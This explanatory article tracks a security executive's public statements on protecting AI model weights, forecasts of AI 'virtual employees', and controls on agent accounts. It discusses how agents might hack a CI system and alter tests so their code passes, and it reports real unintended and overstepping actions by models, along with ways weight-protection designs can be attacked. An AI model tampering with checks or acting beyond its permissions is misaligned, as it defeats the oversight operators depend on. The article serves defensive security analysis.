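# Jason Clinton's public statements on AI security, 2023–2026

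## Protecting model weights: Clinton's case from 2023 onward

Jason Clinton is the deputy chief information security officer (CISO) of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. He was the company's first CISO, the executive responsible for protecting its systems, data and premises. Since 2023 he has spoken publicly about the theft of AI models, about companies giving AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) their own accounts on internal networks, and about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Theft was the earliest of these subjects and, by his own account, took most of his time.

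### Career and change of post

Clinton spent more than a decade at Google, where he worked on ChromeOS and Android Pay, then led security for the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser. Foresight Institute's *Jason Clinton*, a short biography, describes that last job as defence against advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that break into a chosen target and stay there. The typical example is a nation-state attacker, a government-run or government-backed hacking group with the money and patience for long operations.

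Clinton joined Anthropic in April 2023, according to Databricks' *Jason Clinton*, and was responsible for physical security and IT as well as detecting and responding to attacks. Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, recalled that in 2022 Anthropic's security team was him and one colleague, both part-time. By February 2024 Clinton was leading a few dozen people.

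The Stack and Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* both report that Vitaly Gudanets, who had been CISO of Netflix for nearly four years, later took over as Anthropic's CISO and that Clinton stayed on as his deputy. The handover came between mid-2025 and November of that year. Audible's *Confidential Computing Summit 2025* (2025) still lists Clinton as CISO in an interview about protections that Anthropic had adopted in May, but he was deputy by November, when he answered a critic online.

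### The file and the 2023 interview

A neural network is a long series of calculations, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the network predicts well. The developer stores these numbers in a file. Anyone who has the file, the design of the network and enough suitable chips can run the model. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit policy institute, have pointed out that the file is the product of all the computing, data collection and cleaning, and improvements in method that went into training. Someone who steals it gets the benefit of that work for a tiny fraction of what the developer spent.

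The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that runs a model on its own machines can watch for misuse and cut a customer off, but not once a copy runs elsewhere. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests does little to help. For a few hundred dollars, Ladish and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download and run its weights.

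In late 2023 Clinton told VentureBeat that he probably spent "almost half" of his time thinking about how to protect the file holding Claude's weights, which was about a terabyte. Anthropic, which then had roughly 300 employees, put more security effort into protecting that file than any other asset. He said an attacker who copied the whole file would have "the entire neural network".

The reporter mostly paraphrased Clinton's reasons for protecting model weights. By that account, Clinton knew that people thought the concern was about valuable intellectual property, but stressed that Anthropic cared much more about non-proliferation, because the technology in the wrong hands "could be bad". The reporter also paraphrased his list of attackers: opportunistic criminals, terrorist groups and well-funded nation-state operations.

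A firm's reason for protecting its model weights affects which thieves it worries about most. A firm guarding a trade secret worries first about competitors, while one trying to prevent proliferation worries about people who would use the model to hurt others, and a large American rival ranks low among those. Two years later, a dispute over Anthropic's own promises centered on this difference.

Staffing was also difficult. "There are no AI security experts," Clinton said in the same interview, where he also forecast daily software patching. He was looking for strong security engineers who could learn quickly, because new chips and computing clusters arrived every month. He wanted them to protect the weights without slowing the researchers down.

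### Objections in 2023

Some people who build open models thought the effort was misplaced. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late" to worry about leaks because capable weights were already free to download and plenty of people knew how to train more. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued that security usually comes from openness, because outsiders can find the faults, and that protections tend to fail when they depend on nobody knowing how a system works.

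Researchers at Stanford and Princeton made a more careful argument in a Stanford policy brief. They found "quite limited" evidence that open models add danger beyond what closed models and older technology already make possible, and weighed that risk against benefits for competition, innovation and transparency.

Clinton agreed with part of this. The open models of the day, he said, "do not pose the biggest risks that we're concerned about", so governments could sensibly regulate the most advanced models first. This did little to weaken his case, because he was worried about models stronger than any then open. Falcon's point about know-how is harder to answer. If others can train an equal model and give it away, guarding a model's weights only delays access to its capabilities. In the same article, Heather Frase of Georgetown University described a weakness in Patry's analogy with open software.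 A flaw in an operating system mostly hurts the people who installed it, whereas misuse of an open-weight model mostly hurts other people, such as the targets of identity fraud.

Sella Nevo of RAND raised the opposite objection. Nevo was not worried about the models of 2023 either, but thought it "eminently plausible" that within two years models would matter to national security, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. He said that, on a conservative projection, companies were not on track to protect their weights from the attackers who would want them by then. Nevo, Dan Lahav and their co-authors had counted about 40 ways to steal weights, from using stolen passwords to tampering with suppliers, and had found evidence that attackers already use them.

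The forecast held up fairly well. About a year and a half later, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) announced stronger safeguards for the company's new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons, but it could no longer rule this out.

RAND's work also gave the field a scale for security. Ladish explained its five levels as follows:

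| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals making random attempts |
| 2 | Opportunists, such as ransomware gangs and mass phishing |
| 3 | Fairly well-resourced groups without state backing |
| 4 | Most moderately resourced state operations |
| 5 | The best state attackers, when the target is a priority |

Ladish's informed guess in early 2024 was that most AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. RAND estimated that level 5 might need five years of research, and Ladish estimated that it might take perhaps a third of a company's budget. He expected that governments would have to step in, because a company that paid this alone would fall behind its competitors. Level 5 was still a goal in May 2025, when Thiergart (2025) described in *Security* a task force of about 40 people that aimed to give American AI companies the option of level 5 within three years.

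### Defences inside the company

Anthropic published its first recommendations, *Frontier Model Security* (2023), three months after Clinton arrived. It is an unsigned company text, so it is evidence of the programme he ran and not of his personal views. Its main proposal is two-party control, under which nobody has standing access to the systems that train, store or run an advanced model. An employee who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason and receives access for a limited time. The company also recommended two existing sets of rules for secure software, which together make it possible to trace a running model back to whoever built it.

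Clinton's appearances in 2024 add less than their titles suggest. The investment firm a16z published a panel with Clinton and his counterparts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Securing the Black Box* (de la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024) describes the panel as covering misuse by nation-state actors and the changing balance of offence and defence. AI Confidential's *Protecting Our Future from AI With Jason Clinton (Anthropic)* (2024) is a podcast episode on data privacy, sovereignty and "confidential AI". Both are available as recordings with short descriptions, neither of which attributes a particular defence to Clinton.

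The fullest account of Anthropic's security measures dates from May 2025, when the company adopted its ASL-3 Security Standard for protecting the weights of models such as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls. Two-party control now required a physical security key, a written justification and a second person's approval, and permission expired automatically. Company laptops ran only approved software.

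A more experimental measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold Anthropic's weights, so that stealing such a large file takes a long time. At 10 megabits per second, for example, a terabyte would take more than nine days to leave, giving defenders that long to notice. The company called its limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until theft without detection became very difficult, even for an intruder already deep inside its systems. It said it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

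### Weights on someone else's computers

Anthropic also runs Claude in cloud companies' data centres, on hardware that other people control. Ordinary encryption protects the model weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to work on decrypted weights, and whoever controls the machine could copy them while it does. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with hardware that keeps data encrypted while in use and can prove which code is running on it. Clinton has argued for it publicly, most recently in the abstract of a June 2026 keynote, where he called it "the control that protects the control" (Clinton, 2026).

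Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design. In outline it works like this:

1. The owner of the model encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The owner and the cloud company agree on a small loading program. It contains no secrets, so both can read the code and check that it uses the weights only to run the model.
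3. The cloud machine starts this program inside an enclave, a protected area whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. Debugging tools do not work there.
4. The hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs a statement containing it. The statement also carries a public key that the enclave has just generated.
5. A key server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If they match the approved program, the server encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over. Only the enclave can open it.
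6. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model. Everyone outside sees only the encrypted file.

The design assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the enclave, including the host machine and the storage, but it can still be attacked in several ways. The key server is an obvious target. If it runs in the owner's cloud account, an intruder who steals an administrator's login can make a small edit to the access policy and decrypt the weights without touching the enclave. Keeping the key server inside the enclave avoids this, and RAND in effect requires it for levels 4 and 5, but it is hard to build. An attacker can also corrupt the computer that builds the loading program, or run an old version of the program with a known flaw that the key server still trusts. Physical attacks on the chip and faults planted by a supplier remain possible, and someone who steals the encrypted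 file can keep it and hope to break the encryption later.

The design covers only the running of a finished model. A careless backup, or a copy left unencrypted after training, defeats it.

AI chips are a further problem because large models run on many of them at once. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, can decrypt weights internally. Others have to be attached to an enclave on the main processor, an arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic warned is not fully secure. In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan listed securing the links between chips, protecting their memory and managing keys as problems that still needed work from security experts. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia, so its weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or building that handles them. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 noted that Google's chips did not yet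 support the technique.

### What Anthropic promised about state-backed theft

Clinton included nation-state operations in his list of threats in 2023, but they are mostly outside the ASL-3 standard. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It counted criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, its own employees and state programmes with broad targets among those attackers. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with comparable resources.

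The stated reason was that a model at this level would not add meaningfully to the harm such attackers can already do. That is consistent with a concern about proliferation, at least for weapons. It does not address another danger Ladish raised, which is that a state that steals a model may develop it further with less care than the original developer.

Anthropic also narrowed the policy's promise about insiders, people who already have legitimate access. A footnote had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic amended it to exclude all sophisticated insiders, according to the company's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The footnote defines these as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Two-party control exists largely to check such people, so Anthropic had a defence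 against them in place but made no promise about how well it would work.

In November 2025, Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company fell short even of this standard, which included protection against corporate espionage teams. Claude's weights sit in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. If a senior executive at one of those firms ordered a theft, its staff could physically reach the machines, and few data centres had the protections that the confidential computing paper describes. Habryka's complaint was that the policy promised protection Anthropic did not have. Habryka did not call Anthropic's choice reckless, and put the chance that any of the three firms would think such an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%.

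Clinton replied in a comment, "We do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments". He said that Anthropic had made no exceptions for cloud partners and that he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton then said in a brief private message that the May amendment addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic made the same argument, interpreting "insider" to include people at partner firms with authorised access. He said that his main worry at this level of capability was terrorists.

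The policy text partly supports each side. Its footnote on insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", which favours Habryka's reading, but it defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems, which some data-centre staff have. Anthropic also required partners to maintain equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, which fits Clinton's first reply. Outsiders cannot check how well those controls work. Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version.

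Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that under the old policy Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Blockchain.News reported that the new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. To explain the change, Anthropic cited RAND's view that level 5 security is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. The company had asked in 2023 for closer cooperation with government against highly resourced attackers, and by 2026 it gave the lack of such help as a reason not to promise that protection on its own.

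## The 2025 forecast of AI "virtual employees"

Clinton, who in 2023 had described thieves getting into a company's network, was by 2025 also warning about software that companies would let in themselves. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away*, published on 22 April 2025, Clinton, still Anthropic's CISO, described "virtual employees", AI agents that would work inside a company much as staff do.

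The timing in that article is the reporter's paraphrase, and none of Clinton's direct quotations contains a date. Axios wrote that Anthropic expected virtual employees "to begin roaming corporate networks in the next year", which would mean by about April 2026. *AI employees with ‘memories’ and company passwords are a year away* (Nolan, 2025) repeated the forecast in Fortune the next day, using Axios as its source. The headline attributes a definite prediction to Clinton, but the article is less definite, with virtual employees arriving "as early as next year".

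### What a virtual employee is

An ordinary agent in early 2025 did one programmable task, such as responding to alerts about fraudulent emails. Axios listed four things that a virtual employee would have and such an agent lacked:

- a memory of its own
- a role in the company
- its own corporate account and password
- far more autonomy than existing agents

The account matters most to a security team because it determines which systems the agent can access and whose name appears in the logs.

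Clinton said there were "so many problems that we haven't solved yet" in securing virtual employees, including how to protect their accounts. Administrators already struggle to track which accounts can access which systems, and attackers buy reused staff passwords on criminal markets. Anyone who stole an agent's login could access everything the agent could. Because agents can work day and night, activity at odd hours would be a poor warning sign. Companies would also have to decide how much of the network an agent may use and who is responsible for what it does there.

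Clinton's example combined the last two problems. In Axios's paraphrase, an AI employee could "go rogue" while completing a task and hack the company's continuous integration system, which merges programmers' changes and tests them before release. Anyone who controls that system can turn off a failing test or add unapproved code to the product. An agent could hack it without being told to. For example, if the tests keep rejecting its code for a feature it was told to deliver, the agent might find that changing the tests is the quickest way to finish.

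"In an old world, that's a punishable offense," Clinton said, and asked "who's responsible for an agent that was running for a couple of weeks" before it got that far. A company can dismiss a programmer who does this. If an agent does it, the person who set the task may not have checked the work for days, and the administrator who approved the access did so for a different purpose. Responsibility could also fall on the model's developer, which in many cases would be Clinton's own employer. The article does not report an answer from him.

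Clinton said Anthropic had a responsibility to its customers to test Claude thoroughly against cyberattacks, monitor safety issues, and limit abuse by malicious users. Testing against cyberattacks would not help in the continuous integration example, where there is no attacker, but monitoring might if "safety issues" include an agent's own misconduct.

### A new kind of account

Clinton wanted better tools to show companies what an AI employee's account was doing on a system, and to support a new classification of accounts that properly included such workers. Clinton called the security of virtual employees one of the biggest areas in which AI companies could invest over the next few years.

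Companies already have many accounts that belong to no person, which the security industry calls non-human identities. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, counts service accounts, access tokens and the keys that programs use to call one another among them. A service account is a login that belongs to a program and normally covers one job. Okta says non-human identities are hard to secure because they often sit outside the company's central login system, lack a second check at login and keep the same credentials indefinitely.

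A virtual employee would have the weaknesses of a service account and would also be hard to predict. Swanson of Okta made this point later in 2025, in remarks reported by SC Media. Okta had long secured both service accounts and "unpredictable, non-deterministic identities", by which Swanson meant people. Agents would need both kinds of protection at once. Okta had a product to sell, but its assessment is close to Clinton's.

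### Lattice's retreat

Alongside the forecast, Axios cited a failed attempt in 2024 by Lattice, a personnel software company, to treat AI systems as staff. Franklin (2024), in *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment*, announced on 9 July that Lattice would give "digital workers" official employee records, onboarding, goals, suitable access to systems and a manager. Rogelberg (2024), in *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan to give AI ‘workers’*, reported technology executives' complaint that the plan "disrespects the humanity of your real employees". On 12 July Lattice added a note to the announcement saying that it would "not further pursue digital workers in the product".

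Franklin, Lattice's chief executive, later called the affair a misunderstanding. In HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains ‘big misunderstanding’ over AI rollout* (2024), Franklin said the aim had been "to have a human directly in charge and accountable for that AI". The company chart would have shown AI tools in a different colour from people and listed the tools' goals and the person responsible for overseeing them.

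The episode is weak evidence against Clinton's forecast because the dispute was about the status Lattice gave the software, not whether agents could do the work or hold accounts. Lattice had proposed an answer to Clinton's question about responsibility nine months before he raised it with Axios. Its retreat does suggest that companies may adopt such agents without calling them employees, which would make the forecast harder to check.

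### The Las Vegas talk

Clinton gave the forecast more precise dates that autumn at a conference run by IT Revolution, which publishes books and organises events for technology managers. IT Revolution's *Enterprise Tech Leadership Summit Las Vegas* dates the conference to 23–25 September 2025. A full transcript records the forecasts in Clinton's own words. Clinton also told the audience "I'm the CISO at Anthropic", which places the handover to Gudanets between that week and November.

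In *Securing the AI-Powered Future*, Clinton (2025) predicted that in roughly eight to nine months the first startups would offer early, rough versions of "an AI that joins your team". The AI would have a name, accounts for email and the chat service Slack, and a virtual desktop (a computer it operates over the network). It would listen in on team meetings and go through the same onboarding as new staff. Clinton expected the change to play out "in a more fundamental way across the economy" after 18 to 36 months.

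Counted from the conference, the dates are:

| Forecast | Made | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual employees begin to appear on company networks (Axios's paraphrase) | April 2025 | By about April 2026 |
| First startups sell early, rough versions | September 2025 | Late May to late June 2026 |
| Claude writes perhaps 98% of Anthropic's code, up from 80–90% | September 2025 | About late March 2027 |
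| Wider effects across the economy | September 2025 | Late March 2027 to late September 2028 |

The start date moved back by a month or two between the two forecasts, but this small change means little because the first date comes from a paraphrase. The content changed more. The prediction that virtual employees would be working on company networks is stronger than the September prediction that startups would have a rough product to sell, which could come true with hardly any customers. The forecast of wider effects is the hardest to test because Clinton gave no measure of what would count as "fundamental."

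Clinton based the near date mostly on knowledge of products in development: "everyone in Silicon Valley" was working on memory, and Anthropic had recently announced a memory feature. For the later dates, Clinton expected models to keep improving and drew on experience at Anthropic, where automation had reduced the need for junior staff in jobs from IT to physical security. Clinton expected that change to reach the rest of the economy over the same 18 to 36 months, adding "maybe it's not, but this is my view".

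### Why narrow accounts stop fitting

In the talk, Clinton also expanded on the access problem he had raised with Axios. The simplest agent classifies something or answers yes or no, and its owner knows exactly what it can do. An agent with a memory and many tools works out for itself how to tackle a problem, which Clinton said "starts to look a lot more like a person's behavior".

New employees start with no permissions and receive more as colleagues and managers come to trust them. Clinton expected capable AI agents to gain access the same way, because useful work keeps requiring access to more systems. To make a presentation slide, for instance, an agent may need a virtual desktop, then a web browser, then the company's Microsoft or Google office software. At that point, Clinton said, "you need a person account". He concluded that securing AI with service accounts limited to one system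 "doesn't really make sense anymore as the models get smarter".

Companies should therefore treat agents as an insider risk, as they do human staff. Clinton compared a well-run network to an onion with the most valuable assets at its centre. Companies with an insider programme assume that an attacker may already control an employee or a laptop in an outer layer, and they put defences between that layer and the centre. The same defences would slow an agent that went wrong.

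This describes well what happens when companies want more from their agents, but it is a weaker argument that they must accept the result. Security teams generally treat the build-up of permissions among human staff as a fault and try to remove access people no longer need. They could do the same with agents, for example by granting access for one task and withdrawing it afterwards. Agents also need a person's account partly because office software was designed for people, and its makers could change that. The new class of account Clinton asked for in April would be one way to do so. In September, Clinton still listed identity as a problem for the industry to solve.

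An agent also differs from a human insider in ways that ordinary accounts aren't designed for. According to the talk's abstract, agents can start other agents at will and exist in several places at once. Logins from two cities within a minute are a common sign of a stolen password, but they could be normal for an agent.

### Why Clinton preferred detection

Clinton thought companies were more likely to succeed at noticing an agent's misconduct than at preventing it. Managers were asking security teams to deploy AI very quickly, "in some cases with no idea what the right defenses are", so the teams would not have time to build complete protection first. Companies had handled human insiders similarly, with staff who watch for trouble and respond when preventive measures fail.

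To monitor virtual employees, Clinton suggested reviving user and entity behaviour analytics, which builds a profile of an account's normal activity and raises an alarm when the account departs from it. He acknowledged that the technology had been a fad about five years earlier and had turned out "way too noisy", meaning that it raised too many false alarms.

The method could work better with agents because their instructions exist in writing. Clinton wanted alarms when a model strayed outside what it should be doing "based on what a human asked it to do", which is a more exact test than comparison with past behavior. An agent asked to prepare slides has no reason to access the continuous integration system, even if it used that system last week. But a capable agent given a new kind of task every day has few regular patterns of behavior to compare against, so part of the old noise problem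 would remain.

Detection also happens only after an agent has acted, so it suits mistakes that a company can reverse, such as a bad code change that has not yet been released. It helps much less when an agent has sent customer records to the wrong address. Clinton's argument was about what companies could manage in the time available, so it doesn't apply to preventive limits that are quick to set up.

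### Has compute grown fourfold a year for 70 years?

Clinton based these forecasts on a claim about compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Clinton told the Las Vegas audience that compute had grown roughly fourfold every year for about 70 years, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network that Clinton dated to 1957. The abstract of another talk, *An Update from the LLM Scaling Laws Frontier* (Clinton, 2025), includes the same figure. Clinton had used the 70-year span since at least a conference panel the year before, as reported in OODA Loop's *AI is growing faster than companies can secure it, warn industry leaders* (2024), which quotes the words "every single year for the last 70 years".

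The claimed growth rate is far too high. Fourfold growth a year from 1957 to 2025 would multiply compute by 4^68, or about 10^41. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI training, estimates that training took about 690,000 arithmetic operations for the 1957 perceptron and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025. That is an increase of about 7 × 10^20 times, or a doubling each year. At Clinton's rate, the largest model of 2025 would have needed about 10^20 times as much compute as Grok 4.

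Errors in the estimates cannot explain a gap of that size, because Epoch AI considers even its most speculative figures accurate to within a factor of 30 in either direction. The choice of starting point also makes little difference. Based on Epoch's figures, growth averages about 2.2 times a year from Theseus, a 1950 system, and about 1.9 times from a larger perceptron of 1960. Companies may have trained bigger models in secret, but even a secret run a thousand times larger than Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed as the largest known training run in 2026, would only raise the average to about 2.2.

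Fourfold growth is a fair description of the period since about 2010. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 notable systems and found a clear change of pace around that year. Before it, compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with the improvement of computer chips. Afterwards it doubled about every six months. Converted to yearly growth, the estimates compare as follows:

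| Period and models | Growth per year | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all models | About 1.5 times | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale models | About 4.3 times | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Late 2015–2022, the very largest models | About 2.3 times | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2010–2025, notable models | 4.7 times | Epoch AI |
| Since 2020, leading language models | 5 times | Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* |

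The low figure for the largest models is based on only 16 systems, and Sevilla and colleagues warned that the slowdown might be noise. Clinton mentioned "ups and downs" and periods when AI research stalled, but his main error was applying the recent rate to the whole history.

Clinton forecast virtual employees in eight or nine months and wider effects within three years. This forecast requires only that recent progress continue for about that long, so it does not depend on the longer claim. His planning advice to companies had the same short horizon. In Sierra Ventures' *Inside Enterprise AI Security*, an account of a 2024 conversation, he warned that by the time a company finished an AI project there would be "a 4× more powerful model" on the market.

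In that remark, Clinton equates compute with ability. His premise, the scaling hypothesis, is that models become more capable as developers put more compute into them, but four times the compute does not make a model four times as useful. Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while training compute has multiplied. Even this steady rise is not enough to predict when an agent will be reliable enough to hold a company account.

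The shorter history makes the trend look less secure. The fast growth is about 15 years old, whereas seventy years of steady growth would have lasted through several changes of technology. Epoch AI attributes the fast growth mostly to higher spending, which cannot keep multiplying forever. Sevilla and colleagues cited a 2022 report by Lohn and Musser, which concluded that the pace was unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun. Growth continued, however, and in November 2026 Epoch AI expected it to last until 2030.

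Clinton ended the Las Vegas talk with the more modest claim that the current pace would hold for "at least the next two years". Those two years would end in September 2027, a year before the latest date in the forecast of wider effects.

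## How the forecast turned out, and Clinton's 2026 advice on agent accounts

The first of Clinton's dates passed in April 2026. On the anniversary of the Axios interview, *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be* (Wilkins, 2026) called the forecast "dead wrong". Wilkins cited security failures involving agents, a study arguing that agents could never be reliable, and an Anthropic prediction about AI-written code that he considered a failure. These are reasons to doubt that agents work well. But Clinton had forecast that virtual employees would appear on company networks and had warned of security problems there, so security failures hardly count against him. A more useful test is whether agents have the features he listed: memory, a role, an account and far more autonomy.

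### Memory, role, account and autonomy

The best evidence from outside Anthropic comes from Microsoft (2025), which told customers about "agentic users" in November 2025, six weeks after the Las Vegas talk. It described them as "virtual colleagues". Each would have an email address, an account on the chat service Teams and a place in the organisation chart, and could attend meetings and learn from its interactions.

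These accounts are close to the new class of account that Clinton asked for in April 2025. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, the company directory labels each one as an agent and links it permanently to the software that created it. Deleting that software deletes the account. Clinton's description of a virtual employee included a password, but an agentic user cannot have one, which is an improvement because criminals have no password to buy.

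On 1 May 2026, nine days after the Axios date, Microsoft (2026) put Agent 365, its product for supervising agents, on general sale. It fully supported agents that work in the background with their own access. Support for agents that take part in a team's work, which are closer to Clinton's idea, was still in public preview. So was a service, open only to American customers, that gives agents their own cloud computers.

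Anthropic's version came on 23 June, when *Introducing Claude Tag* offered business customers a beta of an agent that staff call on by tagging it in a Slack channel. Fortune covered it under the headline *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (2026). The agent has its own account in each system it uses, according to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*. It can also schedule tasks for itself and respond to events after the person who asked has logged off.

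| Feature | Late April 2026 | Late June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | In Microsoft's preview | Also in Claude Tag, with separate memory for each private channel |
| Role | A place in the organisation chart, in Microsoft's preview | Little change: Claude Tag has instructions for each channel but no job of its own |
| Own account | In Microsoft's preview | Full Microsoft support for background agents; preview or beta for agents in teams |
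| Long autonomy | Days at a time inside Anthropic, by Clinton's account | Still days, short of the "couple of weeks" in Clinton's 2025 example |

The April forecast was therefore right only on its weakest reading, that virtual employees would "begin" to appear. Anthropic held its *Secure the Advantage* webinar on 12 May 2026, three weeks after the Axios date. In it Clinton, by then deputy CISO, said that something like a virtual employee was "already happening inside of Anthropic" and would "soon be happening outside".

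The Las Vegas forecast was more accurate. Clinton had expected the first startups to sell early, rough versions between late May and late June 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Tag in beta in that window. Microsoft's agents, with a mailbox, meetings and a virtual desktop, match his description more closely, and their preview began earlier. If anything, Clinton was wrong about who would sell them, since Microsoft is not a startup. Claude Tag is weaker evidence because Anthropic could make its own executive's forecast come true.

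### How common are they?

Axios' *Anthropic to rapidly expand communications team* (May 2025) restated the forecast more strongly, saying virtual employees would be "more common" within a year. This version is much harder to confirm because the available figures measure something else.

*A Year of Protecting Claude Code*, a blog post by the security company Token Security, cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 23% of respondents were scaling up agentic AI and another 39% were experimenting with it. Those answers cover agents of any kind, including ones that only work through an employee's login. At Anthropic's webinar, about 17% of poll respondents said they could hand a large part of their day to an agent. People who attend a webinar on agents are probably keener on them than most, and the poll question was not about agents' accounts either.

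The largest figure comes from Microsoft (2026), which reported that customers registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 between May and November 2026. It is also the least clear figure, because the product covers agents that borrow a user's access as well as agents with their own, and registered agents may get little use. Virtual employees clearly existed by mid-2026, but it is unknown whether they were common. The date Clinton forecast for wider economic effects has not yet arrived.

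Official guidance on agent security lagged behind the products. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency, was still collecting advice on the subject from companies, including Anthropic.

### Bounded risk and four questions

On 17 July, in *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026) advised security chiefs not to try to remove all risk from agents. He warned that if they refused every request, staff would connect agents without telling them, and nobody would be able to monitor those agents or switch them off. But if they approved requests without controls, something would go wrong and set back the company's use of AI. He wanted the risk to be "legible and bounded", so that a company knows the worst that could happen and chooses whether to accept it.

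Clinton's team asks four questions about each proposed agent. His example is an agent that helps staff deal with technical failures, often at two in the morning. It reads logs from Anthropic's live systems, opens a Slack channel for the people involved and drafts a report afterwards. The answers were:

1. **What untrusted content does it read?** None. Untrusted content is anything an attacker could plausibly write or change, such as outside email or a web page, and could contain hidden instructions. This agent reads only Anthropic's logs and internal Slack messages.
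2. **What can it do, and on whose behalf?** It can read widely, but it can write only Slack messages and new documents. It cannot edit or delete anything, or change permissions. It works for the company under a service account.
3. **How much damage could it cause?** At worst it might post some mildly sensitive log entries in a channel that few people can see.
4. **What can the company observe?** Every action goes to the company's central security log, so staff would notice anything unexpected within minutes.

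To address the risk that the answers describe, Clinton recommends a principle he calls "least agency," under which an agent gets only the narrowest ability that still does the job. For example, an agent that prepares email can save drafts but not send them. Anthropic normally starts with a small group of users, watches what happens and then expands access.

The first answer will not suit every company. Logs often record text that outsiders typed, such as a search or a user name. A company with such logs would have to treat them as untrusted.

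Clinton had also changed his emphasis since Las Vegas, where he had favoured detection over prevention. Most of the guide's seven controls restrict what an agent can reach or do. Only one is mainly about monitoring, and another is an off switch. Detection still matters in the guide, partly because agents act fast. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, and argues that with agents they will need to respond within minutes.

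The guide also promotes Anthropic's products. Clinton states each control first as a general requirement and then as a feature of Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. The general requirements are useful to companies that buy from other vendors. Clinton also admits that Anthropic's formal audit logs do not capture Cowork activity. His claim about the forecast needs more caution, because he writes that agents with their own accounts and multi-day work "already operate inside Anthropic and other organizations" but names only Claude Tag, which customers had been able to use for less than four weeks.

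### Two episodes of unexpected behaviour

After Anthropic upgraded the model behind the incident agent in November 2025, the agent asked another agent for a code fix without being told to, and a human reviewed the fix before release. The incident agent stayed within its permissions, but the four answers had considered it in isolation. When agents can ask one another for help, an account can bring about more than its own list of permissions shows. Clinton concluded that companies should limit access and actions rather than count on a model being unable to do something. He also saw the human review as evidence that the controls had worked, which is fair for this case.

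Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also reports that the company's models took unintended actions on real systems. These reports support Clinton's 2025 worry about agents that overstep while trying to finish a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow goal as one likely cause of the more serious cases. Those cases happened in security tests of models running without their usual cyber safeguards, so they are poor evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would act this way.

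### Did Clinton change his mind about service accounts?

Clinton recommended narrow service accounts ten months after saying in Las Vegas that they no longer made sense for capable agents. He wrote that Anthropic deploys every agent in one of two ways. Some agents run under a service account that does "exactly one thing for the business" and has no human identity attached. Others are used by an employee through their own login. He warned against anything in between, where an agent uses a person's access in systems that the person is not watching.

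Part of the difference is in how Clinton uses the term. He puts Claude Tag at the service-account end, but in 2025 he would probably have called it a virtual employee. It does more than one thing for the business: it can hold accounts in Slack, a code store and a data warehouse, and it does whatever work the people in the channel ask for. Anthropic reports that the teams that benefit most give it generous access from the start.

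The credentials have also changed. According to ForkLog's report on a separate Anthropic guide that Clinton recommends, each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and short-lived access, and shared service-account passwords are unsuitable even at the most basic level. A service account set up this way avoids some of the weaknesses that made older ones hard to secure.

The incident agent runs counter to the talk, in which Clinton had said that such narrow deployments were losing their purpose. It was already running when he gave the talk, and it was still useful a year later. Anthropic as a whole had also acted against the build-up of permissions that he described in Las Vegas. After deciding in April 2026 that its use of agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring, the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights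 or customer data.

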